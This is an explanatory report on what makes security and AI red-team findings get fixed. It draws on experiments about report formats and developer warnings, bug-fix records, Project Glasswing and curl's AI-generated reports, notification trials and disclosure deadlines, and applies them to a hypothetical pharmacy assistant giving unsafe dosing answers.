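A team with several findings has to show how they relate. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested whether people understand these relationships better from a table or a diagram. Each row of the table described one path from a threat to the harm it could cause, including the likelihood and the safeguards. The diagram used icons joined by arrows to show the same information. Participants had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions and could look at the table or diagram while answering.

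In the first study, 69 students each used one format. In the second, 83 participants, about half of them graduates on a professional cybersecurity course, each used both formats on different scenarios. Simple questions required finding items through a single link, such as the assets that a certain incident could harm. Complex ones combined several conditions or added a judgement, such as the worst consequence that either of two attackers could cause. The scores below combine the share of a participant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that the participant found, and a perfect score is 1.

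| Study and type of question | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| First study, simple | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| First study, complex | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Second study, simple | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Second study, complex | 0.89 | 0.73 |

People did better with tables than with diagrams on both types of question. This was surprising for complex questions, because diagrams are usually thought to show relationships better. People using diagrams mainly went wrong by missing correct items. In the second study, they found 68 percent of them, compared with 88 percent for people using tables. Each row of the table repeated the whole path, so readers could look up an answer without following arrows. Tables may also have been easier to search. In the first study, 64 percent of people with a table used a search or filter function, compared with half of those with a diagram.

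*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* reports an online experiment with 61 professionals who had worked for nine years on average. They too understood tables best, and they understood diagrams with text labels better than diagrams with only icons.

In two earlier studies by Labunets and colleagues, participants thought visual methods of assessing risk were more effective than textual ones, although both kinds produced about equally good results. Like the people who preferred the less helpful labels on a risk matrix, they misjudged what worked for them.

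A red team with twenty findings should therefore probably send a table with a row for each finding and columns for failure count, number of tests, estimated exposure and harm. But these questions only required people to look things up, not to decide which risk to deal with first.

### A warning that changed code

Only Gorski and colleagues' experiment measured changes to code. Its 53 participants were Python developers who averaged about 16 years of programming experience. They wrote two short programs in an online editor, one to create and store an encryption key and one to encrypt a text. To give them a reason to care about security, the researchers told them the app was for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places, whose devices might fall into the wrong hands.

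Some participants used an ordinary version of PyCrypto, a widely used encryption library. Others used a modified version that printed a warning if they ran working code with weak encryption. The warning named the weak method, pointed to the file and line, and explained the possible consequence. It then gave secure code to use instead, instructions for turning the warning off, and links to further reading.

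Eleven programs triggered the warning, and 8 ended up secure. In the group without warnings, 22 programs had the same kinds of weakness, and only 1 ended up secure. The warning didn't make participants more likely to break their programs, and it didn't significantly change how usable they found the library.

These numbers are small, and 90 of the 115 people who started with the modified library dropped out, as did 34 of the 62 who started with the ordinary one. But only five of the 90 had seen a warning before they left. Even if all five had gone on to ignore it, about half of the warned programs would still have ended up secure, compared with 1 in 22 without a warning.

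The developers of all 11 programs noticed the warning, but three programs stayed insecure. One developer tried to suppress the message, and the other two ignored it. A study that measured only whether people noticed and remembered the warning would have recorded 11 successes instead of 8.

It is less clear which part of the warning worked. Developers used the secure code suggested in the warning in only 3 of the 8 repaired programs. In the other five, they chose a different secure setting, so they may have needed only to know what was wrong and where. Gorski and colleagues compared the warning with no warning and left comparisons between designs to future work. *Listen to Developers* (2020), a follow-up on the design of these warnings, criticises earlier versions for relying on security experts' opinions and research about end users, without considering what developers want.

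These developers could replace a weak method with a strong one in a few minutes, without asking a manager or postponing other work, and then rerun the program to see that the warning had gone. The pharmacy's engineers would have a harder job because they have no standard replacement and can't confirm a fix with a single run. The testers can still copy some of the warning's features by attaching the three conversations, explaining what could happen to a customer, suggesting a specific change such as blocking dosing answers for certain drugs, and including a test that the engineer can run afterwards.

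None of these experiments varied the report format and counted the resulting fixes. Labunets and colleagues compared how well people understood different formats. Gorski and colleagues measured fixes but tested only one format.

An experiment that did both would need many findings unless the effect was large. Suppose engineers fix 40 percent of findings reported in the usual way and 50 percent of those reported in a better format. Researchers would need about 385 findings in each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A red team that produces 100 findings a year would take nearly eight years to collect all 770.

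## Records of which bug reports get fixed

Large software projects keep the bug reports they receive, along with what became of them. Researchers can use these records to compare the reports that led to a fix with those that didn't, without waiting eight years for 770 findings. But nobody assigned the reports at random, so when one kind of report does better, the cause may be the bug, the reporter or the team that received it, rather than the wording.

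### Windows Vista and Windows 7

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010) examines Microsoft's bug records for two versions of Windows, including how people had edited each report and how the people who handled it were connected. It also draws on a survey of the most active tenth of the people who had handled Vista bugs. Of the 1,773 employees who received it, 358 replied, most of them developers or testers, with a median of nine years at the company.

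Bugs were likelier to get fixed if the person who reported them had a record of fixed bugs. The researchers measured this with a reputation score:

reputation = earlier bugs from this person that engineers fixed ÷ (all earlier bugs from this person + 1)

A tester who has reported 20 bugs, 15 of which engineers fixed, scores 15 ÷ (20 + 1), or 0.71. Adding 1 to the number of reports keeps new testers from getting a top score after only a few fixes. One fix out of one report gives 0.5, while 100 out of 100 gives 0.99. A red team that has never reported anything to the pharmacy's engineers would start at 0.

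Bugs were also more likely to be fixed when the people handling them were on the same team or worked near each other. In the survey, employees also said that the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills mattered.

The analysis left out the priority field because teams used it inconsistently, so the study can't show whether engineers fixed the bugs they had ranked highest.

Guo and colleagues also trained a statistical model on Vista bugs and used it to predict which Windows 7 bugs engineers would fix. When the model predicted a fix, it was right 68 percent of the time, and it identified 64 percent of the bugs that engineers fixed. These figures should be compared with the overall fix rate. If engineers fixed 68 percent of all bugs, someone who predicted a fix every time would be right just as often and would miss none.

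### Why a good record may not cause fixes

Suppose engineers fix 80 percent of crashes and 40 percent of minor glitches, regardless of who reported them. An experienced tester reports 90 crashes and 10 glitches, and engineers fix 76 of the 100. A newcomer reports 10 crashes and 90 glitches, and engineers fix 44. Reputation would predict fixes quite well in these records, even though it influenced no one. Good reporters may simply have learned which bugs are worth reporting.

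Any link between edits and fixes is even harder to interpret. Engineers who intend to fix a bug will usually add notes to the ticket, so many edits are probably a result of their interest. A tester is unlikely to improve a bug's chances of being fixed by making trivial edits to the ticket. People may raise a bug's severity mainly when they already plan to fix it, or the higher severity may persuade a team to act.

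The result about teams is consistent with other research. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues) cites an earlier finding that work split between sites takes about 2.5 times as long to resolve as work at one site. But a bug that stays within one team may also be simpler, because it affects only that team's code. The easiest response for the pharmacy is to have a tester sit with the engineers for a day when the report arrives. That seems worth trying even if the association is mostly due to simpler bugs.

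A better test would keep the bugs the same and change only how the reports reach people, as Facebook did with reports from its code analysis tools.

### Steps to reproduce, and bugs that come back

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Zimmermann and colleagues surveyed developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. Most developers considered three things helpful: the steps to reproduce the bug, a stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed) and a test case. Reporters found these the hardest to provide.

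*Not All Bug Reports Get Fixed*, part of the book *Making Software*, describes a test of whether code samples, stack traces, patches and screenshots are more common in bug reports that get fixed. The test used 150,000 reports, 50,000 from each of three projects. The researchers compared reports marked as fixed with those closed for other reasons, such as "won't fix" or "works for me". They put duplicates in a separate group because engineers may have fixed the same bug under another report.

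In all three projects, engineers fixed bugs sooner when the report contained a stack trace or was easy to read. There was weaker evidence that details in a report affected whether engineers fixed the bug at all. Bugs reported with code samples were more likely to be fixed in Mozilla, but this did not hold consistently across the projects. A stack trace may also indicate an easier bug, because it usually comes from a crash, and a crash with a known location is usually simpler to repair than a problem like a confusing menu.

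An unsafe dosing answer produces no stack trace, because the software runs without error. The closest equivalent is a record of the full conversation, the model version and settings, and the number of times the testers repeated the conversation.

Zimmermann and colleagues analysed what the same 358 Microsoft employees wrote about why bugs get reopened before they are fixed, and the largest group of answers concerned reproducing the bug. According to one employee, developers make a simple attempt to reproduce a bug, close it as "not repro", and pay more attention if the tester reproduces it again. Other bugs stay closed until more customers run into them. At the pharmacy, a bug could stay closed until a second customer receives an unsafe dose.

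Poor descriptions can also lead developers to fix the wrong bug. If a report contains too little information, one employee wrote, the developer "will guess and fix *something*", which may not be what the reporter saw. Another described a team that thought it had reproduced a customer's bug, fixed it, and then learned that it was a different bug. Those tickets would count as fixed until somebody reopened them. At Microsoft, the person who reported a bug usually had to approve the fix before the ticket closed. This check is useful, but approval is weak evidence of a fix if the failure appears once in 130 attempts.

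### Records for AI products

For AI products, public records are much sparser. Microsoft's breakdown of its AI safety and security cases is one of the few that gives reasons for closure. In it, disputes about what counts as a problem outnumbered failures to reproduce by about eight to one. Initial screening probably removed many reports that nobody could reproduce, since only a small share of submissions became full cases. Even so, a tester who reports harmful output to a team like Microsoft's should probably explain which policy the output breaks before adding more examples.

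A confirmed bug may still go unfixed. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on flaws that the company Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws the researchers had identified publicly, but many of the dozens they had reported privately were still unfixed. Researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until a fix is available, so counting only public flaws can make suppliers look faster at fixing them than they are. Because these were security flaws in the software around a model, they are little evidence of how often companies repair a model that gives bad advice.

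### Project Glasswing and its fix rates

A far larger record comes from Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026 to use its models to find security flaws in important software. The flaws are in conventional code, but the project shows what happens when finding problems becomes much easier than fixing them.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. By November 2, 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had received 5,087 reports across 680 projects, replied to 3,635 and patched 629 flaws.

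Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes an analysis of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Depending on what one counts, the same project has at least three fix rates:

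| Fixes counted | Divided by | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,083 reported flaws in the ledger | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, by Anthropic's count | 5,087 reported flaws | 12.4% |

The lowest rate is the least informative about how maintainers respond, because nobody had told them about nearly 33,000 of the candidates. The counts of 217 and 629 use different definitions. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 covers only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

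The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Anthropic's own count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 in September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so each has a reason to prefer its own number.

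In May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, according to a mailing list post on Openwall (2026). The fix rate therefore doubled from 6 to 12 percent in under six months. Part of the increase is because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates, but the rate would still be about 9 percent with all 1,650 or so of them added back. Many of the reports are also recent, and maintainers may still fix those flaws.

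Even the count of 629 may include flaws that maintainers would have patched anyway, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a patched flaw as one for which a patch landed after the report was sent. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. A released patch also protects only the people who install it, so the count doesn't show how many people the reports helped protect.

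### Why so many reports are waiting

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws.

The fix rate falls when reports increase, even if the reports are just as good. A team that can repair 10 flaws a month can fix half of them if it receives 20 reports, but only 5 percent if it receives 200. Fix rates from different years are therefore a risky way to compare an old reporting format with a new one.

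Companies fixing their own software seem to do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model. Customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was faster largely because they were fixing their own code. That fits what Guo and colleagues found about bugs that stay within a team. But Anthropic doesn't report how many flaws those customers found and left unpatched, so we can't calculate their fix rate.

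Checking reports more carefully may help too. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search for flaws and has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Cornelißen attributes this to checking every finding before reporting it and attaching evidence that a maintainer can follow.

The two programmes sent similar numbers of reports per project, 8 for Cornelißen and 7.5 for Anthropic, so the number of reports per project doesn't by itself explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen's projects may have been more responsive, its flaws may have been easier to fix, or its reports may have had more time to be fixed. Anthropic also sent some projects dozens of reports, well above its average.

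Anthropic's data could provide a better comparison. A security firm checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before they went out, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, with a warning that they may contain false positives. The dashboard gives one patch total for both groups. Separate totals would give some idea of how much a human check affects whether a bug gets fixed, although the groups differ in other ways, since some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

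### Reputation when AI writes the reports

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have described this change in unusual detail. In September 2025, they received three or four security reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that they were receiving more than one a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). During one busy week that October, they received about 10 new reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24).

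An assessment takes between a few hours and several days and usually involves several people. At only three hours per report, 10 reports a day would take 30 hours of work. The curl security team had seven members in 2025.

Bad reports used to be easier to recognise. The project closed its bug bounty in February 2026 because it attracted so much junk. A few months later, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that junk was no longer the problem and that almost every report now used AI to some degree. Reports had become long and detailed, but only about 15 or 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. When Bettenburg and colleagues did their survey, a clear report with a test case was a sign that somebody had put in some work. A model can now produce one for almost any suspicion, so a neat report is weaker evidence that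 the problem is real, though a test case that fails when the engineer runs it is still good evidence.

The curl project had a small, unplanned test of whether maintainers rely more on reputation instead. Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl, so Stenberg thought it worthwhile to join the company's new scanning service. The first delivery contained 45 findings. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week* of November 14 that the maintainers considered five of them confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

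Five out of 45 is 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 percent. The sample is too small to show whether reports from a source with a good record did better or worse than curl's usual 15 or 16 percent. They were clearly less reliable than Anthropic's published rate of 94.2 percent "true positives" might suggest. That rate covers only findings that security firms reviewed, whereas *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's page for the scanning service, says the service sends reports without human review. The rate also counts duplicates, and real bugs the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

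This suggests keeping a separate record for each way of producing reports. Maintainers who trusted Anthropic because of one carefully checked flaw had little evidence about its unchecked reports. The pharmacy should keep one record for findings that a pharmacist has confirmed and another for findings that only a model has graded.

The reputation score from the Windows study would also be unfair to a source like this. Anthropic's own totals would give it a score of 629 ÷ 5,088, or 0.12, because the formula counts every report still in the queue as a failure. A red team that reports many real problems to busy engineers could get the same score as one that reports nonsense. A fairer score would be the share of assessed reports that engineers confirmed.

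Even that measure depends on what counts as a success. If only confirmed vulnerabilities count, 40 of the 45 curl findings would be failures, though most of them were real bugs. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's public label for reports that are "just a bug" and says that anyone with a convincing argument can have the decision reconsidered. An engineer may fix such a bug without the fix appearing in a count of repaired vulnerabilities.

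A source's record also includes its severity ratings. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. An engineer who sees nine out of ten reports marked urgent will soon stop treating the label as urgent. The curl project has responded to its own overload by keeping only high and critical reports private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the rest now go to a public tracker, where outsiders can help assess them, and that over 90 percent of submissions in recent years have fallen below "high".

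### Patches written by AI

AI that can find flaws can often write patches too. Anthropic's scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes with its reports, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). In August, the company announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching (TNW, 2026). A person must still review and approve every patch produced under that scheme.

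That review can use up much of the time saved. In October, Stenberg described a steep rise in code changes made with AI. Some were poor and came with long explanations that the contributors didn't seem to understand. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Writing a first patch also helps curl's maintainers make sure they understand a flaw. A maintainer who receives a finished patch has to understand the flaw some other way, or approve the change without understanding it.

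AI-written patches probably help most when the engineer knows the code and has a reliable test. Many companies fixing their own software meet both conditions, perhaps including the customers who patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The pharmacy is a poorer fit because its fix is expensive to test. An AI agent might write a new dosing filter in minutes, but showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If a pharmacist checks them all at $5 each, the retest costs $15,000, half of the $30,000 budget for the whole fix.

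## Field trials of how and when a report is delivered

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that developers went from fixing almost none of the bugs that the tool Infer reported to fixing over 70 percent of them, after the company changed when the reports arrived. Infer looks for errors in code without running it. At first, it ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team read the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. Almost nobody acted, although the team had worked to get false positives below what it believed was 20 percent.

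The team then set Infer to check each code change when a developer submitted it for review. Infer took about 15 to 20 minutes and posted its comments alongside the reviewers' comments. The analysis and its false positive rate had not changed, but the fix rate rose to over 70 percent.

The developers were less surprised than the Infer team and offered two explanations. The first was that switching context takes effort. A developer who gets a report about an unrelated problem has to put aside the current one and take in another, whereas a developer in a code review is already thinking about the code being reported on. The second was that old bugs are often not relevant to the person who receives the report. Whoever caused the bug may have left the company, and whoever inherits it may never have worked on that code, but a comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone who cares about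 that change.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Chance can't explain the difference, since even 2 fixes out of 25 would be hard to reconcile with a true fix rate above 26 percent. But the bugs were probably different, because at review time Infer normally reports only problems the change introduced, while the nightly list covered code already in use. A developer can reasonably decide that an old bug nobody has complained about can wait. Ignoring a review comment is also awkward, because a colleague can see it and may ask about it before approving the change. A "fix" at review time means the developer updated the change and the warning went away, which is weaker evidence than a retest of the product.

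Lists can work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers use a similar tool, Zoncolan, partly through a screen where they can search and sort all its alarms. If an issue is important enough, they create a task for the product team. Facebook says people act on over 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports, but it counts creating a task as acting.

The pharmacy's dosing failure is more like an item on the nightly list. It has no single code change to attach to, because the unsafe answers come from some combination of the model, its instructions and a missing filter. It also may not be obvious who should receive the report. Facebook's *Fix Fast*, an account of a later effort to speed up repairs, found that when a task had three or more owners before someone resolved it, reassignments took nearly half the total time. Facebook added a button labeled "I'm not the right owner",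 which sends the task to the next most likely person. The pharmacy's testers could save time by asking who controls the assistant's instructions and filters before they write the ticket.

*Fix Fast* also reports that engineers fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it while writing the code, in hours during review and in days once it is in the product. Early reports surely help, but the defects that reach the product may also be harder to fix.

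### Writing to strangers about security flaws

The best randomised evidence on delivery comes from researchers who scan the internet for flaws and write to the people responsible. They send different messages to randomly chosen groups, leave a control group uninformed until the end, and scan again to see who has made repairs. The second scan lets them measure repairs directly instead of relying on closed tickets.

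Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, contacted thousands of network operators about three problems: industrial control systems reachable from the public internet, firewalls with gaps, and servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. The researchers emailed some operators directly. For others, they told a national computer emergency response team (CERT) or asked the American CERT to pass the information on.

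*Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) reports that two days after a detailed direct email about firewalls, 9.8 percent of operators had fixed at least one machine, compared with 3.1 percent of those whose national CERT got the report and 1.4 percent of those assigned to the American CERT. After two weeks, the repair rate with detailed direct emails was 2.4 times the control rate for firewalls and three times the control rate for industrial systems. No message made a significant difference for the flooding servers, whose operators had already received several rounds of warnings from others.

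These successes are modest. Even the best approach got at most 18 percent of operators to fix anything, and only about 40 percent of those who fixed at least one machine fixed all of them. The firewall trial also had no true control group. The researchers had to alert everyone before a related study came out, so they used repairs in the 25 days before the emails as the baseline.

Intermediaries did badly in another large trial. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, reported flaws in nearly 36,000 websites in 2016, some directly and some through CERTs or hosting companies. The five hosting companies with the most affected sites, 2,082 in total, didn't open a single report. Of the 20 regional CERTs, 10 acknowledged the email but opened none of the reports. A red team report that has to pass through a risk committee and a product manager could get stuck the same way.

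Four trials with control groups show how much results vary. One is the 2016 trial just described. In 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues compared six kinds of email (*Didn't You Hear Me?*). In the other two, described below, researchers wrote to German website owners in 2018 and 2019.

| Year and problem | Fixed in the control group | Fixed in the notified groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, known WordPress flaws | 23.3% | 25.1–26.5% |
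| 2016, flaws specific to one site | 2.2% | 8.6–16.8% |
| 2017, WordPress flaws | 14.2% | 15.8–17.7% |
| 2017, source code left open to the public | 13.0% | 20.4–25.8% |
| 2018, private server files and settings left open | 4.3% | 39.3–64.3% |
| 2019, a missing privacy setting | 9.2% | 33.9–76.3% |

The control groups are needed to estimate how many repairs the emails caused. After an email, 26.5 percent of owners fixed a WordPress flaw, but nearly nine in ten of those repairs would probably have happened anyway, because many sites update WordPress routinely. Any count of AI failures that disappeared after a red team reported them may likewise include some that a new version of the model removed by accident.

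### Where the readers go

Most emails in the earlier trials failed before anyone had a chance to weigh the evidence. In 2016, the researchers put the technical details in an online report, and owners opened it for only 5.8 percent of the sites. In 2017, one group's emails contained an image that showed when somebody had opened the message. Among 1,548 sites with exposed source code, the results were:

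- someone opened the email for at least 490 sites
- someone read the full report for 129 of those
- 96 of the 129 fixed the problem

Among owners who read the report, 74 percent fixed the problem, but they were only about 8 percent of the people the researchers were trying to reach. Owners who opened the email without reading the report fixed 24 percent of their sites, against 13 percent in the control group. Some of them may have learned enough from the short email to fix the problem, although people who open their email are probably also better at looking after their websites.

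Readers of the WordPress report were less likely to make the repair, and only about 36 percent did. When Stock and colleagues asked 360 of those who hadn't why, 15 replied. Six thought the repair was unnecessary, in some cases because they planned to stop using WordPress. Others worried that an update would break something or said that the site's content wasn't their responsibility. Three didn't know about the warning, even though somebody had opened the report. Some of these are good reasons that a better-written email would not have changed.

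Reminders had mixed results. A second email made no difference in Li's trial. In 2017, a first reminder was followed by more repairs to exposed source code, but a second was not. If the pharmacy's engineers have ignored two messages, the testers should probably find out why before sending a third.

### How much to explain

Trials disagree on whether sending full details brings more repairs. In Li's trial, emails that included them were about 55 percent more effective after two days than short ones. The gap then narrowed and was not statistically significant. Detailed emails did save time. Of the 23 operators who wrote back for more information, 15 had received the short version without a link and only 3 the detailed one. In Stock and colleagues' 2016 trial, WordPress owners in the former control group were later emailed full details, and they made fewer repairs than owners who had received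 a link. Spam filters may have caught the longer messages.

For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), Maass, Clement and Hollick contacted operators of German websites that exposed files or settings meant to be private. Half the messages also described how an attacker could use the information, to test the effect of adding this detail.

| Message | Fixed within a month |
|---|---|
| Email | 39.3% |
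| Email with attack description | 40.4% |
| Letter | 64.3% |
| Letter with attack description | 51.9% |

The attack description made almost no difference to emails and seems to have made letters less effective. Maass and colleagues hadn't expected this and could only guess at the cause. The drop came from the mildest problem, a page that lists a server's software and settings. For the other problems, messages with an attack description did slightly better, though the numbers were small. One possibility is that a general warning sounded more alarming than an accurate account of a minor risk. If so, the description worked as it should, by showing people that the problem was minor. A red team that explains a small risk well should expect fewer fixes for it, and counting this as a failure would discourage honest reports.

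Overall, letters led to repairs in 59 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for emails. Sending 500 letters cost about €400 in postage and printing and took about five hours of work. That would bring about 95 more repairs than 500 emails, at roughly €4 in postage and printing for each extra repair. Letters avoid spam filters, may seem more trustworthy, and may reach different people, such as a manager instead of a technician.

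*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 trial that varied the reason given to website owners for fixing a problem. The 4,594 owners used Google's visitor statistics without a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses, which German authorities consider a breach of data protection law. Some messages called this a privacy problem, some said it broke the law, and some also mentioned the possible fine. After about a month, before any reminders, 30 percent of owners in the privacy group had fixed the problem, compared with 43 percent of those told about the law and 50 percent of those also told about fines. The sender made less difference, with 45 percent of owners acting on messages from a university law group and 39 percent on messages from a computer science group.

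This suggests that the pharmacy's testers should name any rule the dosing advice breaks. The finding about fines is harder to apply to a company, since an engineer doesn't pay them. Pressure can also lead to unwanted repairs. Of the owners who complied, 36 percent did so by removing Google's statistics altogether. An engineer worried about a lawyer might likewise stop the assistant from discussing medicines at all.

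Website owners had to work out whether a stranger's email was a fraud, and some phoned the university to check. Engineers usually know their red team, so letterheads and spam filters matter less to them. The website owners' repairs were also easy, typically deleting a file or changing a setting. The trials are therefore better evidence about how to get someone's attention than about how to persuade a busy team to do weeks of work.

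A company could run a better trial on its own findings without withholding any of them, by randomising the format of the report or the time of delivery. It would have to stop the groups from influencing each other. One administrator in the 2016 trial got a warning about a single site and repaired several. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a trial in which the control group was notified only at the end, partly because those companies might have alerted business partners in the other group. Engineers talk to each other too, so giving each team one format would be safer than alternating formats within a team, though it would require even more findings than the 770 calculated earlier.

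### Deadlines and publicity

Outside researchers can publish their findings, which an internal red team usually can't. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. According to Schoen (2022), a member of the team, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. They missed the deadline for only one flaw that year, though they needed a two-week extension for 14 percent. From 2019 to 2021, makers fixed 351 (93 percent) of the 376 flaws reported, according to a summary on the research site CPS-VO. They declined to fix 14, and the other 11 remained unfixed.

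Project Zero's percentage is far above Project Glasswing's 12 percent, but the two projects differ in many ways besides the deadline. Project Zero reported about 125 flaws a year, far fewer than Glasswing, and many of Glasswing's recipients were volunteers. Project Zero also has no comparison group of makers without a deadline, so we can't tell from its figures how much the threat of publication contributed.

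Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, compared software flaws that became public with flaws that didn't. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. But flaws weren't made public at random, so the result may depend on how one adjusts for the differences between the two groups. A 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code challenged the belief that publicity makes patches faster, using a plot of data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared. A simple plot can also mislead, for example if flaws in neglected products are more likely to become public.

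The main objection to early disclosure is that it helps attackers. After a serious flaw in Drupal, a program for running websites, became public in 2014, attackers broke into thousands of sites within seven hours. Google (2015) replied to this kind of objection that skilled attackers often already know about the flaws its researchers find in important products. That is a fair point about spies and professional criminals, but publication also informs less skilled attackers.

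It can be hard to warn many people privately. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes finding the same flaw in 1,756 open-source projects. Contacting all the maintainers confidentially wasn't feasible, and attackers can read public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. For some projects, the researchers therefore posted a request to get in touch and published a patch only after 30 days without a reply. Only 14 percent of the projects they notified fixed the flaw.

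Project Zero is now trying a compromise. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish who received the report, which product has the flaw and when the 90 days end. This puts some pressure on the maker at once, without describing how the flaw works.

A similar compromise might suit AI failures that a malicious user could exploit, because anyone can copy a prompt and there may be no complete fix to wait for. But when the failure is an accident, such as the pharmacy's assistant giving a customer a wrong dose, publishing it gives attackers little and could lead customers to check with a pharmacist. A 90-day deadline would still be hard to enforce, because it takes thousands of conversations to show that the failure has become rare. An engineer in a hurry could block the three reported questions and call the problem fixed.

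### A public audit of face analysis

An early test of how publicity affects AI products measured their failure rates. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit reported that three companies' services for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit that August, adding two companies that the first audit hadn't named, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

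| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and made large improvements. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured their earlier error rates, and they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies received their results privately before publication, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from embarrassment and how much from learning about the problem. The second audit also used the same set of photographs, so a company may have improved mainly on pictures like those.

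### Turning findings into release tests

A team can deliver a red team finding at close to review time by turning it into a test that runs whenever the product changes, as Microsoft's RAMPART tool allows. An engineer who rewrites the pharmacy assistant's instructions could then learn that the new version gives unsafe doses while they still remember the change clearly. Facebook goes further with one common type of crash. Once a file is free of the coding problems that cause it, a marker in the file blocks any later change that would reintroduce them.

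The case for doing this with AI failures rests mostly on the analogy with Infer, which is weak because Infer normally ignores problems that predate the change. The dosing failure is already in the product, so a test that only compared the new version with the old one would find no difference and let it through. A test with a fixed limit would catch the failure, but it could also block an engineer who had only reworded the assistant's greeting. That engineer would complain, like the developers with the nightly list, that the problem has nothing to do with their work. The team would do better to fix the failure first and then use the test to stop it from returning.

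The team has to calculate the limit because the failure is rare. Suppose the fix lowers the rate of unsafe answers from 0.75 percent to 0.1 percent, and the team wants to block any release that brings the old rate back.

| Rule for blocking a release | Good releases blocked (0.1% unsafe) | Bad releases let through (0.75% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe answer in 400 conversations | 33% | 5% |
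| Four or more unsafe answers in 1,000 conversations | 2% | 6% |

The stricter-sounding rule would block a third of good releases, and engineers would soon learn to rerun the test until it passed. The second rule is much better but needs more checking. If a pharmacist reads all 1,000 answers at $5 each and the team releases a new version every week, the test costs $260,000 a year. In the example, the failure would cause only about $90,000 of harm a year, even if every real conversation resembled the tests.

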